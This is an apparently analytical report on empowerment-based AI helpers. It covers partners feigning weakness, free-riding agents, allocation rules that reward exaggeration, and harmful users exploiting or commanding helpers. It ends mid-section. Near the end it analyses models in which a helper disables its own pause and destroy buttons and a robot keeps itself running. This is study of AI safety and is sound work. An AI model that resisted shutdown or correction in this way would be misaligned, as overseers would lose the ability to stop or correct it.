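This is the reverse of the two-button case, though both methods start from effective empowerment. The button helper tries to make its partner's actions matter more, while Empower takes over the typing that matters least.

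Ellis and colleagues chose all the training text in advance, so there is less room for manipulation here. A programmer can change the code the assistant sees, but not what it has learned to do. The programmer also has to accept the next few lines as a language model would usually write them, since one wrote the solutions in the training data. A programmer who writes clear, standard code in order to type less isn't really exploiting the assistant.

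### Pilots with simulated faults

The nearest evidence on how a partner's apparent incapacity affects help comes from simulations that Du and colleagues ran before their *Lunar Lander* study with people. They trained a program to fly the craft while it could see the landing site. They then impaired it in four ways:

- The passive pilot did nothing.
- The laggy pilot repeated its previous action with a probability of 85%.
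- The noisy pilot took a wrong action 30% of the time, such as going down instead of up.
- The sensor pilot moved left or right according to where the site was, but never used the main thruster.

For each pilot, they trained one copilot with the empowerment bonus and one without it, then tested every copilot with every pilot. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a successful landing with the best copilot of each kind.

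| Pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Laggy | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Noisy | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Sensor | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The noisy pilot gained most from the bonus. Without the bonus, the copilot made this pilot perform worse than it did alone, presumably because a copilot that has to guess the landing site from the pilot's inputs is easily misled by wrong ones. Keeping the craft steady helps even if a third of the inputs are mistakes. The bonus made almost no difference to the laggy pilot.

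These pilots were impaired and were not feigning, but their results suggest what a capable pilot would lose by imitating them. The unimpaired program landed 58.2% of the time with no copilot. If a landing is worth *v* and flying takes effort *e* per game, the program gets 0.582*v* − *e* by flying alone and 0.097*v* by doing nothing beside a copilot with the bonus. Doing nothing is better only if *e* is more than 0.485*v*, or more than 0.523*v* with the copilot that lacks the bonus. The bonus makes doing nothing slightly more attractive, but a capable pilot who cares about landing would still do better by flying.

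The true loss may be different. Du and colleagues give no result for the unimpaired program with a copilot, which would be the fairer comparison. A pretender could also let the copilot handle the descent and take over just before touchdown, which the impaired pilots could not do.

### Partners that learn to do less

People often do less when a machine helps them, without intending to deceive anyone. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) describes this as "slacking" in patients who practise movements with a robot's help. Their effort falls slowly and automatically when the robot guides them and errors stay small. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early walking robot whose designers had not actively addressed slacking, and in the other, the robot moved people's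 wrists while they stayed passive.

*Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes a robot that learned how much force each stroke patient's arm needed. The patients let it take over most of the lifting. Engineers then changed the program so that the robot reduced its force whenever errors were small. The patients put in more effort, and their errors rose only slightly.

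Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, worked out how fast such help has to fade. In their model, when there are no errors to correct, the person keeps a fraction *f*ᴴ of their muscular effort from one step to the next, and the robot keeps a fraction *f*ᴿ of its force. The robot that best balances the person's errors against its own force has

*f*ᴿ = *f*ᴴ / (λ*K*² + 1),

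where *K* is the stiffness of the limb and λ is the penalty on the robot's force. The denominator is greater than 1, so the robot always lets go faster than the person does. If the person keeps 90% and the robot 80%, for example, 59% of the person's effort and 33% of the robot's force remain after five steps. With these figures reversed, the person would come to rely on the robot. Emken and colleagues tested the method on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill, where the robot also pushed one leg upwards to imitate an impairment. Its assistance faded to zero once they had also programmed it to ignore the normal variation in people's steps.

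Artificial agents also learn to do less. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) called this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They found it in teams that learn from a single shared reward, and attributed it to each agent seeing only part of the environment.

Laziness also appears when effort is penalized. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in a simple kitchen. Both agents gained 1 point when either picked up an onion and 10 when either put one in a pot, but each lost 0.2 points for every move it made. With standard training, one agent always learned to avoid moving while the other did the work. When the researchers paired agents from different training runs, some pairs consisted of two idle agents and scored badly.

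Their remedy is to train each agent against an imaginary opponent that makes its teammate behave worse, but only within a limited distance of its real behavior. One of their examples shows why this helps. Two agents each get 1 point if at least one of them works, and an agent that works loses 0.4 points. If its teammate always works, an agent gets 1 point for idling and 0.6 for working. But if the teammate works only with probability *q*, idling earns *q* on average, so it is better than working only when *q* is above 0.6. An agent that takes seriously the chance that its teammate won't work will therefore do some of the work itself. In the kitchen, free-riding disappeared once the agents were cautious enough.

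Qu and colleagues also prove that in two-player games of this type, the two agents' effort costs can differ by at most δ once their aversion to this risk exceeds *C*/δ², where *C* depends on the game. Halving the allowed difference may therefore require four times as much risk aversion. This remedy changes the partner, so a helper's designer can use it only if they also train the partner.

In teams of language models, a detail of the training formula can cause one agent to contribute very little. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and the other carries out the steps. They measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and checking how much the predictions for the next message changed. During training, the second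 agent's influence fell almost to zero. This agent often returned a blank or copied the planner, which did nearly all the reasoning. The pair's score on a standard test fell from 75.0 to 74.4 after training.

The formula divided each conversation's contribution to learning by its number of turns. Each turn of a two-turn conversation therefore got twice the weight of each turn of a four-turn conversation that reached the same answer. This favoured anything that ended conversations quickly, including empty replies. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6. Zhang and colleagues then removed the division, rewarded messages for their influence and trained the second agent to discard its earlier work when it had gone wrong. Averaged over seven tests, the pair scored 58.4 with these changes and 52.0 without them, while a single trained agent scored 55.1.

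Zhang and colleagues' influence reward is similar to effective empowerment, since both measure how much one agent's action changes what comes next. Their method rewards each agent for its own influence, which gives it a reason to contribute. An empowerment-based helper is instead rewarded for its partner's influence, and the partner loses nothing directly by staying idle.

Poor results from a team don't prove that anyone is holding back. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares how human groups and groups of debating language models fall short of their potential productivity as they grow. Its fitted curves imply that groups of four people achieve between about 49% and 87% of their potential, and groups of four language models at most 30%. According to the paper, the losses are similar only in shape, which does not show that the models loaf as people do.

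A partner that learns from experience can evidently discover that it benefits from doing less, even if it has no idea what the helper believes about it. If the helper then treats low effort as a sign of low ability, the result is much the same as feigned incapacity, though none of the agents in these studies pretended to be incapable.

### Harder ways to fool the helper

One defence is to estimate the partner's ability from the environment, as Du and colleagues did by simulating random moves. Their copilots kept learning while people played. A player could still influence which positions came up, but could not make a position look better by acting differently in it. However, such a helper may overestimate what its partner can do, as in the door-and-crate example.

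If the helper has to learn from behaviour, it can ignore how often the partner takes each action and consider only whether the partner has ever taken it. Someone who splits their presses 90 to 10 would then get the full 1 bit. This works better when the helper combines evidence from varied situations. The scheming flatmate gets up after the washing is done, which shows that he can get up. If the helper assumes he could also have got up beforehand, it counts 1 bit in both situations and gains nothing by doing the washing. To fool this helper, he would have to stay on the sofa all the time. But some people really can do things in the morning that they can't do in the evening, and this helper would overestimate what they can do in the evening. It would also have little data on the results of actions that its partner seldom takes.

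A long record of past performance can also help. In the door-and-crate example, a helper that maximised ICCEA power held the door for a partner who seemed to open it less than 71% of the time. If the helper uses the overall average and has seen the partner succeed in 9 attempts out of 10, three staged failures are enough to bring the average down to 69%. With a record of 90 successes in 100 attempts, it would take 28. The helper could instead judge the partner by its best run of ten attempts, which later failures cannot lower, but then someone who has since injured an arm would get no help with the door. If a designer let old records expire after a month, say, the injured person would wait up to a month for help, and the pretender would have to keep failing for just as long.

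Training a helper with many partners limits how much any one of them can influence it. If it learns equally from a hundred people, the scheming flatmate supplies only 1% of its experience. He can still exploit whatever it learned from the other 99, and the helper will suit unusual partners less well.

A designer could also try to detect low effort directly. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes giving each language model in a team credit by comparing the result with what would have happened without its contribution. This would expose a partner that adds nothing, but an unwilling partner and an unable one would get the same low score. To tell them apart, the helper could gradually withdraw its help, as the rehabilitation robots do. If the partner then contributes more, it was capable of more, but if it doesn't, it may be unable or may be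 withholding effort until the help returns.

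## What happens when several agents compete for help?

A helper with several partners has to decide whose options to increase first, so a partner that looks weak can draw help away from one that needs it more. For example, if one flatmate pretends he can't work the washing machine and another does his washing for him, a third flatmate who needs help has to wait. Whether the pretence works depends partly on the rule the helper uses to add up different people's power.

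### Two partners and one job

Suppose A can reach eight rooms and B can reach five. The helper has time to unlock two more rooms for one of them, and it believes what they say. B is honest, but A considers claiming that it can reach only four rooms. The example is original to this report, but the last rule in the table comes from Heitzig and Potham.

| What the helper adds up | Gain from helping an honest A | Gain from helping B | Gain from helping A if it claims four rooms |
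|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rooms | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bits | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| −1 ÷ number of rooms | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.083 |

A helper that counts rooms sees a gain of two in every case, so it chooses at random, and A's lie doesn't change the odds. A helper that adds up bits would help B if A were honest, but the lie makes A look like the better choice, so A ends up with ten rooms and B stays at five.

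Under the last rule, the helper also turns B away, and by a wider margin. The liar's apparent gain is almost 1.5 times B's under this rule, compared with 1.2 times when gains are measured in bits. The wider margin can change who gets help. If the helper could unlock three rooms for B but still only two for A, B's gain would be 0.68 bits, and the helper would choose B despite the lie. Under the last rule, B's gain would be only 0.075, and A would still get the help.

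The three rules differ in how much weight they give an extra room for someone who already has *X* rooms. When the helper counts rooms, the weight is the same for everybody. When it measures in bits, the weight is roughly proportional to 1/*X*, and under the third rule it is roughly proportional to 1/*X*². If a partner appears to have half as many rooms as before, its priority therefore stays the same under the first rule, doubles under the second and quadruples under the third.

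A more sceptical helper would still be easier to fool under the last rule than when adding up bits. Suppose it thinks A's claim is true with probability *q*, and that A has eight rooms if the claim is false. It chooses A over B if *q* is above 0.62 when it adds up bits, and above 0.55 under the last rule.

Counting rooms doesn't protect B from every lie. In the example, the helper can only unlock new rooms. If the four rooms A claims to have lost were behind a door that the helper could hold open, holding it would seem to give A four rooms, while helping B would add only two. All three rules would then favour A. A would avoid the effort of opening a door, and B would go without two rooms.

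B could also start lying. If B claims three rooms, A can claim two, and B can then claim one. If lying carries no penalty, both end up claiming to be stuck in a single room, and the helper tosses a coin, as it would have if it had counted the rooms itself. A third person who honestly reports three rooms gets no help.

### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham had good reasons for choosing a rule that favours the weak. Their helper tries to maximise

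−Σ 1/*X*,

where the sum runs over everyone affected and *X* is the effective number of goals a person can reach, or 2 raised to their ICCEA power in bits. The full formula also raises the sum to a power, which discourages the helper from trading power now against power later. That doesn't affect who comes first at a given moment.

One aim was to stop a robot concentrating power in the hands of a few, so the total must rise whenever some power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their positions. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle. Adding up each person's power in bits doesn't satisfy it, because taking a bit from one person and giving it to another leaves the sum unchanged.

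The other aim was to protect a person's "last binary choice". Someone with two options contributes −1/2 to the sum, and someone with one option contributes −1, so taking away that choice lowers the sum by 1/2. Giving more options to another person who already has two can't make up for this, because their contribution starts at −1/2 and always stays below zero, so it rises by less than 1/2.

Trades between people with many options are easier. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a helper may take one of *k* options from one person if it gives at least two to someone else who has *k*, or at least five to someone who has 2*k*.

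In their later paper, Heitzig and Potham derive the rule from axioms. At one stage of the proof, three kinds of sum remain: a sum of powers of *X*, a sum of logarithms, and a sum of terms of the form −1/*X*^ξ, where ξ (xi) is greater than zero. Counting rooms is an example of the first, and adding up bits is the second. Either of two further axioms is enough to rule out these first two kinds. One is the Pigou–Dalton principle. Under the other, some losses are so bad that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

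The exponent ξ sets how strongly the helper favours the weak. The earlier paper uses ξ = 1, which protects a person's last choice against the interests of only one other person. With two others, the helper would take that choice if doing so raised both of them from two options to five, because their combined gain would be 0.6 and the loss 0.5. In general, Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against at least 2^ξ − 1 others who start with two options each. Extending it to a thousand such people would require ξ to be about 10.

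A higher ξ helps keep a crowd from outweighing one person's last choice, but it also makes looking weak more rewarding. Appearing to have half as many options multiplies a partner's priority by about 2^(ξ+1), which is 4 at ξ = 1 and 2,048 at ξ = 10. With ξ = 10, the helper in the example would choose A over B, whose need is real, even if it thought A's claim of weakness was only about 11% likely to be true.

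Heitzig and Potham concede that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, which hold that some choices belong to a person no matter how much others would gain by taking them away. That is a good argument when the helper can see who is weak, but it gives the helper no way to judge how far to trust someone who only appears weak.

A designer could keep part of the protection by giving priority only to agents below a floor. The helper would put anyone with fewer than two rooms first and count rooms for everyone else. To get priority, A would then have to claim that it was stuck in one room, which is a bigger lie and probably easier to disprove. But an honest person with three rooms would get no priority over someone with thirty.

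### Sharing out a budget

Much of what helpers provide, such as time or money, can be divided. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot generally splits a resource equally between two people who turn it into power in the same way, as long as each extra unit adds no more bits of power than the one before. If each extra unit adds more than the one before, the split can be unequal. In one of their examples, a person's power in bits is the square of their share of the resource, and the robot gives everything to one person.

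When people start from different levels, the same rule helps the weakest first. Suppose ten people have 3 bits each, and a helper has 20 units to share, each of which gives its recipient 1 bit. If everyone is honest, each person gets 2 units and ends up with 5 bits. If one person claims to have only 2 bits, the helper tries to bring everyone to 4.9 bits. It gives the liar 2.9 units and the others 1.9 each, so the liar, who actually started with 3 bits, ends up with 5.9.

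Hiding one bit therefore gains the liar 0.9, while each of the other nine loses 0.1. With two people, the liar would gain 0.5. The gain is larger in a bigger group because more people share the loss, which also gives each of them less reason to object. Lowering ξ wouldn't help, since any value above zero makes the helper even out the bits.

An artificial partner might also pose as several partners. Suppose A appears as two agents with four rooms each, and unlocking the same two rooms helps both. The helper would count a gain of four rooms, or 0.167 under the −1/*X* rule, compared with 0.057 for helping B. Even a helper that counts rooms would then choose A. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes about who counts as a human in very large settings. With software partners, the helper would also need to know how many there are.

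### What happens to bystanders

Most empowerment-based helpers built so far serve only one person, which avoids having to add up power across people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* calls this person the user and measures how the help affects a bystander. It adds up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, once with a trained helper and once with a helper that acts at random. If the total is lower with the trained helper, that helper has disempowered the bystander.

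They also prove a theorem about when this happens. Some of the helper's actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. The bystander ends up disempowered if the trained helper chooses such actions often enough and its other actions don't benefit the bystander enough to compensate. These conditions almost amount to the conclusion, but the theorem does direct attention to how often the helper takes such actions, since their availability alone does no harm.

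The 400 random grids mentioned earlier come from a test suite called Disempower-Grid. Each is five squares by five, with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. The researchers trained one helper to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal. The table shows the share of grids in which the bystander was disempowered, at each level of helper ability.

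| What the helper can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives did about equally badly when the helper had to walk up to the boxes, with no statistically significant differences between them. The differences in the last two rows were significant. The researchers suggest that a helper that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so one that maximises empowerment is less likely to harm the bystander by accident.

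The rate does not measure how much empowerment the bystander lost. If any shortfall counts as disempowerment, as the definition implies, a helper whose effect fluctuated around zero would disempower the bystander in about half the layouts. This makes the figures in the first two rows hard to interpret, though 96% is clearly bad.

In the layouts with the most disempowerment, the helper caused it in different ways. In one, the helper could push boxes but not pull them back. It pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it moved boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, and the helper left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. This counted as disempowerment because the baseline was a random helper, which would sometimes have moved the box by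 chance. A comparison with a helper that stood still would presumably have shown no harm in that layout.

### Why one helper froze the bystander

The two objectives differed most clearly when there was an option to freeze the bystander. Adding this option raised the rate from 58% to 96% with goal inference. With empowerment, the rate fell from 31% to 27%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

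According to the researchers, a goal-inferring helper treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and freezing the bystander removes that noise. The empowerment-maximising helper works out the user's options by simulating a bystander that moves at random. Because this calculation already accounts for the bystander's movement, the helper has less to gain by freezing them.

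This restraint comes from how the helper estimates empowerment, not from concern for the bystander. A helper with a better model of the bystander might predict that the bystander was about to block the user's way, and freeze the bystander to prevent it.

The estimate, like Du and colleagues' method, relies on simulated random moves, so neither person could easily feign incapacity by behaving differently. The bystander also could not attract help by looking weak, because this helper gives the bystander no weight.

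The experiments didn't test this. The users and bystanders were path-planning programs that headed for their goals and never adapted to the helper or tried to mislead it. The researchers name an adaptive bystander as an important next step.

### Counting the bystander too

An obvious remedy is for the helper to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports a preliminary test of this in 110 further layouts, where people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. A helper that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those 106, maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference.

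This significantly reduced the user's reward across the 106 layouts and raised the bystander's. In the one layout the researchers illustrate, both people still did better than with a random helper, so the user still got some help. The researchers weighted both people equally but note that there is no agreed way to choose the weights. The method also requires the helper to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

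Empowerment is measured in bits, so adding up two people's empowerment brings back the incentive to look weak. Suppose A in the room example is the user and B is a bystander. A helper that serves only the user unlocks two rooms for A, so A has no reason to lie. A helper that gives A and B equal weight unlocks the two rooms for B unless A claims to have only four rooms.

The designer could give the bystander a smaller weight. If B's bits count for less than 0.66 of A's, A gets the help without lying. If they count for more than 1.2 times A's, B gets it even if A lies. A's lie changes the outcome only between those two values, a range that includes equal weights. Outside that range the lie is useless, but only because the weights already determine who gets the help. The limits would be different with a different number of rooms.

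If the helper also considers bystanders' interests, they too can feign incapacity. Bystander B could claim to reach only two rooms and draw the helper's attention away from the user. Protecting bystanders from neglect therefore means the helper has to be wary of more people.

### Exaggerating to a shared robot

Researchers have studied strategic behaviour towards a shared helper mainly for helpers that learn what people want. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that watches several people, infers their preferences and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so each may have a reason to mislead the robot.

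They apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about procedures that turn several people's choices into one outcome. Ideally, each person would have a best choice whatever the others did, so nobody would need to strategise. Gibbard proved that, if people's preferences can take any form, a procedure with this property must restrict the outcome to two possibilities, let one person choose, or pick at random among procedures of these kinds. None of these is an attractive way to run a shared robot.

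Many robots that learn from demonstration try to match the average of what people show them, so a person can get more of what they want by exaggerating. Suppose A wants the robot to spend 70% of its time in the kitchen and the rest in the garden, while B wants 30% in the kitchen. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot settles on 50%. To get 70%, A would have to demonstrate 110%, which is impossible, but demonstrating 100% raises the average to 65%. If B responds by demonstrating 0%, the average returns to 50%, and the robot hasn't learned what either of them really wants.

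Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best exaggeration even for complicated tasks, so a task's difficulty doesn't protect against exaggeration. Whether exaggerating benefits a person depends on who else is demonstrating. In an earlier paper, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) tested one simulated person with two different companions. She did best by demonstrating honestly when the companion valued something she also valued, but she did better by misleading the robot when the companion cared only about something she had no use for.

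With an empowerment-based helper, people would exaggerate their weakness instead of their preferences. The problem is easier to state when every partner wants more help, because their preferences are then more predictable than those Gibbard's theorem allows for. If claiming weakness has no downside and nobody can check the claim, a helper removes the incentive to lie only if each partner's claim has no effect on that partner's own share of the help. Tossing a coin and taking turns both meet this condition, but neither gives the weakest partners priority.

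### Making people live with their lies

As a remedy, Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot learn from actions that have real consequences for the person who takes them, an arrangement they call collegial. People who demonstrate their preferences by doing their own work lose something each time they act against those preferences. If that work matters enough to them compared with what the robot does later, demonstrating honestly is their best strategy whatever the others do.

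The direct consequences needed to make someone honest can be large. In the simulated grid, the strategic person became honest only when she gave her own demonstration more than about 100 times as much weight as the robot's actions. Smaller consequences still discourage strategic behavior. When three people voted on three options and a vote had no direct effect on the voter, a third of possible preferences gave the voter a reason to vote strategically. That share fell to a ninth when each voter also received the option they voted for once, with the same weight as the group's decision.

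The earlier paper gives a formula for how much practice the robot should watch. If a person's favourite option is worth 0.6 and the next best 0.4, each false demonstration loses them at least 0.2, and fooling the robot gains them at most 0.6. If the robot acts once after watching 30 demonstrations, a person who lies in more than a tenth of them will do worse than an honest one. By the same reasoning, a robot that acts 100 times would need to watch about 3,000 demonstrations.

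The two-partner example also changes if A has to act as if its claim were true. While A is pretending, it can use only the four rooms it admits to and the two new ones, for a total of six, compared with eight if it had been honest. Once it can stop pretending, it can use ten. If each room is worth the same, A gains from lying only if it has to pretend for less than half the time that it has use of the new rooms. A partner that the helper sees only briefly can easily meet that condition.

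### Medians, matching and lotteries

Another approach is to change how the helper combines what people report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an AI system is trained on several people's judgements, one strategic person can substantially distort what existing methods learn. It also proves that any method that completely removes the incentive to lie must perform *k* times worse than the best policy, where *k* is the number of people. The paper instead proposes a cautious method based on medians that approximately removes this incentive. Under certain conditions, the method approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and samples grow.

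Using the median can keep one person's exaggeration from changing the robot's schedule. Suppose three people want the robot in the kitchen for 30%, 50% and 70% of its time. If the third demonstrates a preference for 100%, the average rises from 50% to 60%, but the median stays at 50%. This works because all three share one robot and one timetable. A helper that can unlock rooms for either A or B has no middle option, so it couldn't use a median of their claims to decide whom to help.

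Language models can exploit a weak allocation rule if they understand it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents report their preferences to a central procedure that matched them with partners. The agents knew the preferences and the number of places. Under the Boston mechanism, which considers first choices first, agents that misreported their preferences got partners they liked better. Under EADA, a more complicated procedure, few gained by misreporting and many ended up worse off, even where a well-chosen lie could have worked. The agents lied about what they wanted, so this is only indirect evidence about feigned incapacity. But "help whoever can do least" is an even simpler rule than the Boston mechanism, so agents would probably work out how to exploit it.

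When lying takes effort, a helper may do best by ignoring small differences. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) analyses a planner with a few identical items and a larger number of applicants, who can spend effort to look more deserving than they are. The planner wants to give the items to the most deserving but also to limit wasted effort. The best rule ranks applicants strictly in some ranges and partly randomises in others. With two applicants and one item, it uses a lottery when both fall in a middle range, with better odds for the more deserving. With many applicants and items, the lottery covers those near the cut-off, where a small exaggeration would otherwise make the most difference.

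We can try the same idea on A and B, with looking weak in place of looking deserving. Suppose the help is worth 1, and A or B loses 0.2 for each room it hides. If the helper always chooses whoever seems weaker and B is honest, A can hide four rooms, losing 0.8, and win the help. Now suppose the helper gives priority only to people who appear to have fewer than three rooms, and tosses a coin between those who appear to have three to eight. If A and B are both honest, each gets the help half the time. To be certain of it, A would have to hide six rooms and lose 1.2, while B would have to hide three and lose 0.6. Either would gain only 0.5 on average, so both do better by being honest.

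B now gets the help half the time instead of never, and nobody wastes effort on pretending. But B would have got it every time if A had been honest and the helper had put the weaker partner first. Someone with only three rooms also gets no better odds than A. The lottery also works only if lying takes effort. If hiding rooms took none, A and B would both claim to have two, and a person who really had two would have to enter the lottery with them.

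## Can a partner with harmful aims exploit help that ignores goals?

A partner with harmful aims can often get what it wants from an empowerment-based helper without deception. Suppose a man can enter four rooms of a building, and the helper can unlock a fifth, which belongs to a neighbour. Unlocking it adds log₂(5/4) = 0.32 bits to his empowerment whether he intends to feed her cat or steal her television, even if he tells the helper he plans to steal it.

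The theoretical case for empowerment-based assistance also covers helping a burglar, because the theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* concerns average reward over all possible goals, and his counts as much as anyone else's. Empowerment rewards having an option, even one the agent would never use. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff, although it never would. Similarly, most people who could rob their neighbours don't, but the assistant would give the same help to the few who would.

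The coding assistant trained by Ellis and colleagues has the same gap. It completes predictable text, and much of a password-stealing program is as predictable as any other code. The language models they started from may refuse some requests because of earlier training, but the assistant's rule for where to stop a completion doesn't depend on what the program is for. Ellis and colleagues report no test with harmful users.

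### Would guessing the goal help?

Goal inference does worse than empowerment-based help if the helper serves whatever goal it infers. A helper that infers that the burglar wants the television might unlock the door, unplug the set and carry it to his van. An empowerment-based helper would also unlock the door, but it probably wouldn't carry the television for him. Inferring the goal protects the neighbour only if the helper also refuses to serve some goals.

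If the helper tries to infer its partner's goal, a burglar has a reason to disguise his. Suppose 1 partner in 100 is a burglar, and burglars try other people's door handles on 80% of visits, compared with 2% for everyone else. When the helper sees a partner try a handle, the probability that the partner is a burglar rises from 1% to 29%. When a partner doesn't try one, it falls to 0.2%, so a burglar who avoids trying handles looks safer than the average partner.

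But the disguise limits the help he gets. If he pretends he wants to go to the kitchen, the helper only helps him get there. To get into the neighbour's room, he needs an innocent reason, such as the cat. Goal inference with refusals therefore does better than empowerment when few innocent goals require the dangerous help. It does little better with a kitchen knife or a car, which people want for many innocent reasons.

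He may also have to stop pretending eventually. If he heads for the neighbour's door instead of the kitchen, a helper that is still watching can stop helping, but an empowerment-based helper might already have unlocked that door.

Heitzig and Potham avoid goal inference because people's goals change and because the same behaviour can fit several goals. A partner that deliberately acts as if it had a different goal makes its real goal even harder to infer from its behaviour. A partner with harmful aims is also a hard test of the working hypothesis in their later paper, that a completely goal-agnostic approach is enough to make AI systems safe as well as useful.

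### Taking command of the helper

The burglar may gain more from controlling the helper than from any door it unlocks. The helper is part of his surroundings, so if it responds reliably to what he does, he can use it to bring about anything it can do. Suppose he can reach four rooms, and the helper can do any of eight jobs on command. If he can choose the room and the job independently, he has 32 possible outcomes, which gives him 5 bits of empowerment instead of 2. Unlocking two more rooms instead would add only 0.58 bits.

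Salge and Polani use this effect in their substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. Their robot instead tries to increase the human's empowerment, its own empowerment and "human-to-robot transfer empowerment", the most information that the human's actions can carry about what the robot later senses.

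Transfer empowerment takes the place of obedience. In one simulation, the robot copies a person's movements whenever it can see the person clearly, and transfer empowerment is high in the places where it can. The person and the robot don't need a common language. If the robot always responds to a gesture in the same way, the person can learn what the gesture does and use it as a command.

A burglar can learn the gestures as easily as anyone else. Salge and Polani also describe a video-game companion, driven by its own empowerment and the player's, that kills two enemies who threaten them both. Its choice doesn't depend on the enemies' empowerment or on who started the fight. A burglar's robot might likewise kill a householder holding a cricket bat. Salge and Polani say their proposal isn't a complete account of ethical robot behaviour.

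The helper designed by Heitzig and Potham takes orders by committing to plans in advance, for example by assigning them to labelled buttons. They prove that if the helper serves one perfectly rational person and can bind itself to any plan, it does best to commit to its best plan immediately. If it has only a few buttons, it would choose the set of plans that best covers the person's possible goals. If those include harmful goals, a button may serve one of them, and in their model the helper can't back out once someone has pressed that button.

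The more reliably the helper obeys the burglar, the less other people can do to stop the helper. Salge and Polani note more generally that if one agent fully controls part of a shared environment, no other agent has any control over that part.

### Means of self-harm

Heitzig and Potham analyse whether their helper would give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes almost all the others. In their model, the person can otherwise achieve the equivalent of *x* goals, the pill adds *v* (less than 1), and the person takes it with probability *p* at each step. The helper discounts each later step by a factor γ. When *x* is large, it provides the pill only if, approximately,

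*p* < ((1 − γ)/γ) × *v*/*x*².

With γ = 0.99 and *x* = 100, the chance of taking the pill must be below about *v* in a million per step. If *x* is 10, the limit is about a hundred times higher, so people with less to lose get the pill more easily.

This is sensible as long as the helper's estimate of *p* is right. If the estimate depends on how the person behaves, someone who wants the pill has a reason to seem cheerful. They could then get dangerous help by feigning harmlessness, much as someone can get ordinary help by feigning incapacity.

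Heitzig and Potham's general method is harder to fool in this way, because the helper predicts what people will do by averaging over all their possible goals. But the helper then treats everyone alike. If one goal in a thousand calls for the pill and all goals are equally likely, the helper estimates *p* at about 0.1%. That is roughly a thousand times too high, so nobody gets the pill. Withholding a coma pill would matter to few people, but the same reasoning could keep a useful medicine from patients who would take it safely.

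### Pause and destroy buttons

In the analysis mentioned earlier, Heitzig and Potham found that their helper usually leaves its pause button working and disables its destroy button. The exceptions depend on how likely the person is to press each button and how much they could achieve without the helper. In their example, the person can achieve 100 goals with the helper running and fewer without it, and each working button adds one goal. If the person presses each button with a probability of 1% per step, the helper never leaves the destroy button working. If the probability for the destroy button is only 0.1%, the helper leaves both buttons working, provided the person could achieve at least 92 goals without the helper.

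They report that the helper disables both buttons only if the person could achieve about one goal without it. This threshold seems much too low. Suppose the person can achieve 20 goals without the helper. On the −1/*X* scale, a working pause button raises the score from −1/100 to −1/101, a gain of about 0.0001 per step. But the helper then spends about 1% of its time paused, when the score is −1/21, which lowers the average score by about 0.0004 per step. The helper therefore does better with both buttons disabled.

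By the same arithmetic, the true threshold is about 49 goals. The formula behind the published figure appears to omit the chance that the person destroys the helper while it is running, which would explain the difference. So with these numbers, a helper that roughly doubles what a person can achieve would stop that person from pausing it.

All these results are derived from small models with assumed probabilities. Nobody has observed them in a deployed system.

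Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their helper might sometimes prevent people from pausing or destroying it. They are not sure this is undesirable, because it happens only when it increases people's total power. That defence works only if the helper measures power correctly and counts everyone's. If the helper serves only the burglar, its score doesn't increase when the neighbour is able to pause it, and any pause lowers the score. The helper then has a reason to disable any button she is at all likely to press.

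Salge and Polani have a better reason to be wary of stop buttons, since switching off a robot in the middle of a vital job can hurt someone. They also expect a robot that maximises human empowerment over a long enough period to protect itself, because it can't help anyone once it has broken down. A robot that served only the burglar would have the same reason to keep itself running.

### Whose empowerment?

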